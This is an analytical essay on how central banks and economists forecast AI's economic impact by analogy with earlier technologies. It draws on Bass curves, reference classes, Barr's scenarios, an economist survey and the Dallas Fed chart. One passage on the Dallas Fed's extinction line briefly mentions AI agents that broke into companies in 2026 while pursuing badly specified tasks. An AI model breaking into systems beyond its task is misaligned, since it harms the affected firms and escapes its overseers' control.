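A later test found a much smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict how many people would take up two government schemes in a European Union country, one subsidising students' laptops and the other training parents in internet safety. Experts who recalled similar schemes were 8.4% more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. In this version the experts made the final forecast themselves,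 and they recalled only one case each on average.

Experts forecast more accurately in groups. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of everyone's answers improved accuracy by 27%. Five experts who compared past cases over dinner and agreed on a forecast improved it by 54.4%. The second result comes from one group on one evening, but it suggests that a committee debating precedents might do better than one official choosing them for a speech.

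### Borrowing an adoption curve

The ECB's slow path takes its pace of adoption from earlier technologies. Companies do something similar when they forecast sales of a product they haven't launched, usually with an equation named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass:

> new buyers this year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × people who have not yet bought

Here *p* measures how many people buy without waiting for others, and *q* measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest. In a market of 100 people with *p* at 0.02 and *q* at 0.4, two people buy in the first year. Once half the market has bought, eleven more buy in a year. Sales then slow as fewer people are left to buy, so the total number of buyers follows an S-shaped curve. Most researchers take only *p* and *q* from earlier products and estimate the size of the market in some other way. Official forecasters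 likewise use history to estimate how fast AI will spread, and lists of tasks to estimate how much work it could affect.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested forecasting by analogy on American consumer electronics. They fitted curves to the sales of 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used them to forecast sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. Every method they tried tended to give large errors, even though they had dropped earlier products whose sales gave nonsensical values for the curve's equation.

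Averaging several earlier products was more accurate than using the single most similar one, though using more than five or six added little. In Green and Armstrong's study, by contrast, pooling all the recalled cases lowered accuracy from 46% to about 40%. The results probably differ because the product forecasts were of adoption speeds, which can be averaged, while Green and Armstrong's were of outcomes such as a strike or a settlement, which can't.

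For AI, this supports basing adoption forecasts on several technologies instead of on electricity or the computer alone. Even a careful average of them needs a wide margin of error. If forecasts based on camcorders go badly wrong for digital cameras, a forecast based on electric motors is unlikely to be precise about AI.

### The reference class

Reference-class forecasting is a more demanding form of analogy. A forecaster collects a large group of similar past cases and assumes that the new case will fall within their range of outcomes. Green and Armstrong retell a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to illustrate the method. Kahneman's team was planning a school course and expected to finish the proposal in 18 to 30 months. A colleague who had seen many such teams then recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and Kahneman's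 team ended up taking eight years.

The Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure for public works. He found that rail projects had cost an average of about 45% more than planners forecast. Under British guidance from 2004, planners were to add 40% to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for a four-in-five chance.

Planners can forecast a railway's cost from past projects because dozens of railways have been built and their costs recorded. AI has no comparable group. Economists usually name only four or five general-purpose technologies since 1760, chosen because they transformed the economy, so the list leaves out failures. In Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum, the most useful fact was that 40% of similar teams had given up. A proper reference class for AI would be the technologies that people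 once expected to transform the economy, including disappointments such as nuclear power. Nobody has compiled an agreed list.

Green and Armstrong's own work shows that careful procedure can't make up for a badly chosen list of cases. They later compared warnings about global warming with 26 earlier alarms. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but disputed their choice of cases and their scoring. They had marked the forecasts about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as wrong in direction. That would mean radon saves lives, whereas most experts think it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. A reader of the blog added that none of the 26 alarms was scored as accurate. Officials' lists have the opposite bias because they consist of successful technologies.

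### How leaders choose precedents

Decision-makers often stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The agency's officials decided that Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable port and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

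In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded that American officials reached most of their 1965 decisions on Vietnam by analogy. They relied above all on the Korean War, which they took as evidence that American troops could hold back an invasion from the north as long as they did not provoke China. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation, pointed instead to France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong found that officials tended to pick precedents for surface similarities and kept them after colleagues pointed out the differences.

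In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a remedy they taught to American officials. Before using a precedent, an official should separate what is known about the present from what is unclear or presumed, then write down the likenesses and differences. One of their cases is from 1976, when President Ford's advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and the government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a swine flu that never spread. An official comparing AI with electricity this way would have to list AI's agency among the differences.

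Comparisons may also affect what the public wants. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. People who read that crime was a beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher policing than those who read that it was a virus. Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no such effect. Reading about crime made people favour tougher policing, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in 2015, so it probably exists in some conditions but is fragile.

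Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 comparisons for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and described cases in which the choice of analogy influenced how officials and courts regulated new technology. These cases are better evidence that analogies matter in government than the crime experiments are, because the people in them had real decisions to make. But historical cases can't show what the same officials would have decided with a different comparison.

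### Two missed turns in productivity

Official forecasters missed the last two large changes in American productivity growth. Fed staff were forecasting growth of about 1.25% a year when the boom of 1996 to 2004 began, and growth was then at least twice that. Greenspan spotted the boom, but he did so by looking at pay and profits rather than at earlier technologies.

The economists Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams showed in 2007 how slowly forecasters learn about such changes. In the 1970s and the 1990s, economists' forecasts of long-run productivity growth closely followed a simple rule:

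> new forecast = old forecast + a small fraction × (latest growth − old forecast)

Suppose forecasters close a tenth of the gap between their forecast and actual growth each year, the old forecast is 1.25%, and growth jumps to 2.75%. The forecast rises to only about 1.9% after five years and about 2.2% after ten. This caution is sensible because most jumps in productivity growth are temporary. But if a boom lasts nine years, forecasters will accept that it is real only as it is ending.

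Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. *Productivity and Employment*, an article on Money and Banking, the economics blog co-written by Stephen Cecchetti, compares early official estimates of the output gap (actual minus potential output) with today's estimates for the same quarters. From 2002 to 2014 every early estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 percentage points on average, meaning officials thought the economy had more unused capacity than economists now believe it had. They would have made this error if they had kept assuming boom-era growth, but the financial crisis also damaged potential output in those years, so the missed slowdown explains only part of it. Across all 111 quarters since 1993, the average error was 1.2 points, and in 21 quarters the official estimate had the wrong sign.

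Britain's record is similar. When the OBR started work in 2010, it expected productivity growth to return to roughly 2% a year. Growth stayed far below that, and the OBR repeatedly postponed the recovery. In November 2025 it cut its assumption to 1%.

These errors all came from assuming that the coming years would resemble the country's own recent average, not from choosing the wrong past technology. That assumption is also an analogy, though forecasters don't present it as one. Comparing AI with an earlier technology at least prompts them to consider that the average might change.

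### Barr's scenarios

Many officials now describe several possible futures instead of choosing one precedent. Barr describes three, and he names precedents only for the ones that resemble the past.

| Scenario | What happens | Past cases | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster, and most displaced workers retrain or find new jobs | The productivity boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s | Comparable to that boom, or stronger |
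| "Jobless boom" | AI agents, robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of the work, and a large share of people become unemployable | None | "Unprecedented", with no figure |
| Stall | Progress stops for lack of training data, electricity or capital, or investors pull out | Railways before the panic of 1893, fibre-optic cable, email and search engines | A modest boost that fades |

The jobless boom scenario has the most detail about people. In it, work survives mainly in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers want a human, and start-ups built around AI replace firms that can't adapt. Barr said society would have to rethink the safety net. But the scenario doesn't include an unemployment rate or dates, so a central bank would have to invent them to use it in a model.

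Barr did not attach probabilities either, though his base case was that disruption to jobs would be painful but fairly short. His argument against lower interest rates also depends on the scenario with the most familiar precedent, because it relies partly on households expecting higher pay. In a jobless boom, many households would expect lower pay, and if a stall ended in a crash, the Fed would probably cut rates, as it did in 2001.

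### What economists expect in each scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) gives the numbers that Barr left out. Its survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire, which took eight hours on average, described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. It asked respondents how likely each level was and what the American economy would look like at each level.

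| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software jobs AI can do | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer | |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Labour productivity growth by 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

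The last two rows give the median economist's answers. The economists' median forecast for GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, for which the AI specialists expected 3.7%. For the late 2040s, the specialists expected 5.3% and the economists 3.5%.

The economists' overall forecast for productivity growth, 2.0%, is the same as their forecast for the slow scenario, even though they gave a 61% chance to something faster. Weighting their forecasts for the three scenarios by probability gives 2.4%. This gap is what one would expect if the economists started from the recent growth rate of 1.94% and adjusted it too little. It doesn't prove they made a mistake, because medians from a group don't have to add up like one person's answers, and people tend to pick round numbers.

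Comparisons with past technologies seem to have lowered the forecasts. When economists explained why powerful AI would raise growth only modestly, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Yet the survey counted AI as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. This partly removed high cost, one of the obstacles that had slowed electric motors. The questionnaire included a reminder that regulation, habits and reorganisation could still cause delay.

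In the survey, Karger and colleagues also found that economists differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how capable it will become. According to Money and Banking, disagreement over the economic effects explains about 16% of the variation in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth, roughly fifty times as much as disagreement over capabilities. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. Evidence about how firms respond to those abilities would help more, but for now forecasters rely mostly on analogies to predict that response.

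*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers, lists historical parallels even for the figures in the rapid scenario. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. Economists expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, a share last reached in 1939. The economists thus expected a world in which AI outperforms people at most tasks to grow about as fast as the 1990s. The weak-link argument could explain that forecast, but so could a reluctance to predict an unprecedented growth rate. The economists were much less sure about this scenario, and their typical range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7% a year.

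### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which charts American output per person since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the third, output shoots upwards because machines learn to produce everything, and in the fourth it falls to zero because humanity dies out. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reported that the chart was circulating among policymakers and investors.

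Wynne and Derr called the two extreme lines hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving them much weight. They preferred the path with an extra 0.3 points, which would leave income per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars above trend. The 0.3 points is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0, which has a median of 1.5. Output per person ends the decade about 3% above trend with an extra 0.3 points and about 16% above with 1.5. The chart has no line for the median, or for anything else between the 0.3-point path and the extremes of abundance and extinction.

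The extinction line also depends on an analogy. Wynne and Derr describe machines that overtake human intelligence and "become malevolent". They call this a recurring theme in science fiction, but one that scientists take seriously. The AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 showed no malevolence and were pursuing badly specified tasks. A scenario based on badly specified tasks would start with smaller accidents, and a forecaster could check it against the record.

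Extending the trend line also compares AI with earlier technologies, though less obviously, because growth of 1.9% a year since 1870 includes the effects of electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers. Continuing the trend therefore assumes that something equally important will come along. If that is AI, its contribution is already in the trend, and adding 0.3 points on top counts part of it twice. Barr made a similar point in a footnote, writing that as the effects of earlier innovations fade, new ones such as AI might be needed just to keep productivity growth near its historical rate. Officials who call AI the new electricity should therefore forecast roughly average growth, unless they expect AI to be bigger than electricity was.

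The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of experts, and Money and Banking reports that its members most often rank AI's eventual importance alongside electricity and the car. They see about a one-in-three chance that it will rank with the printing press. Cecchetti, who co-writes Money and Banking, is a member of the panel. These answers are forecasts by analogy, but they include probabilities, which few official comparisons do.

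### Probabilities and decisions

A scenario is most useful to a central bank if somebody says how likely it is, what evidence would confirm it and what the bank would then do. Neither Barr nor Warsh did this for each of his scenarios. Karger and colleagues do give probabilities in a working paper published by the Chicago Fed, where Karger works, but the views in it are not the Fed's. Their survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in AI.

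Statisticians can judge how wide a range of scenarios should be by checking how often ranges drawn from past data would have contained the actual outcome. Lunsford and West (2023) did this for American growth, productivity, inflation and interest rates, and used the results to interpret the 25-year projections of the Social Security Trustees, who oversee the US public pension system. The ranges were meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, but most of those for interest rates were too narrow. The approach measures ordinary uncertainty well, but it draws on the same past as the baseline, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a jobless boom is.

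Money and Banking suggests choosing policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. In the Taylor rule, with the usual weight of one half on the output gap, the 1.5-point error of 2002 to 2014 would have made the recommended rate 0.75 points too low, for years. Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed a difference rule that avoids estimating the level of potential output:

> change in the interest rate = response to inflation above or below target + response to output growth above or below potential growth

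Orphanides found that errors in early estimates of the change in the output gap were about a tenth as large as errors in early estimates of its level. But the rule still needs an estimate of potential growth, which AI might change. In the survey's three scenarios, economists expect productivity growth of 2%, 3% and 4% a year by 2050.

The blog also recommends that the Fed name in advance the evidence that would make one scenario more likely, and report on it regularly. Unemployment would be a poor indicator, because economists expect it to be 5% in 2030 in both the slow and moderate scenarios. The share of working hours in which people use AI would distinguish the scenarios sooner. It was between 1.3% and 5.4% in late 2024, and experts expect about 18% by 2030. But, like the adoption surveys, this measure would miss most of the unsupervised work done by agents, which is largely what a jobless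 boom would consist of.
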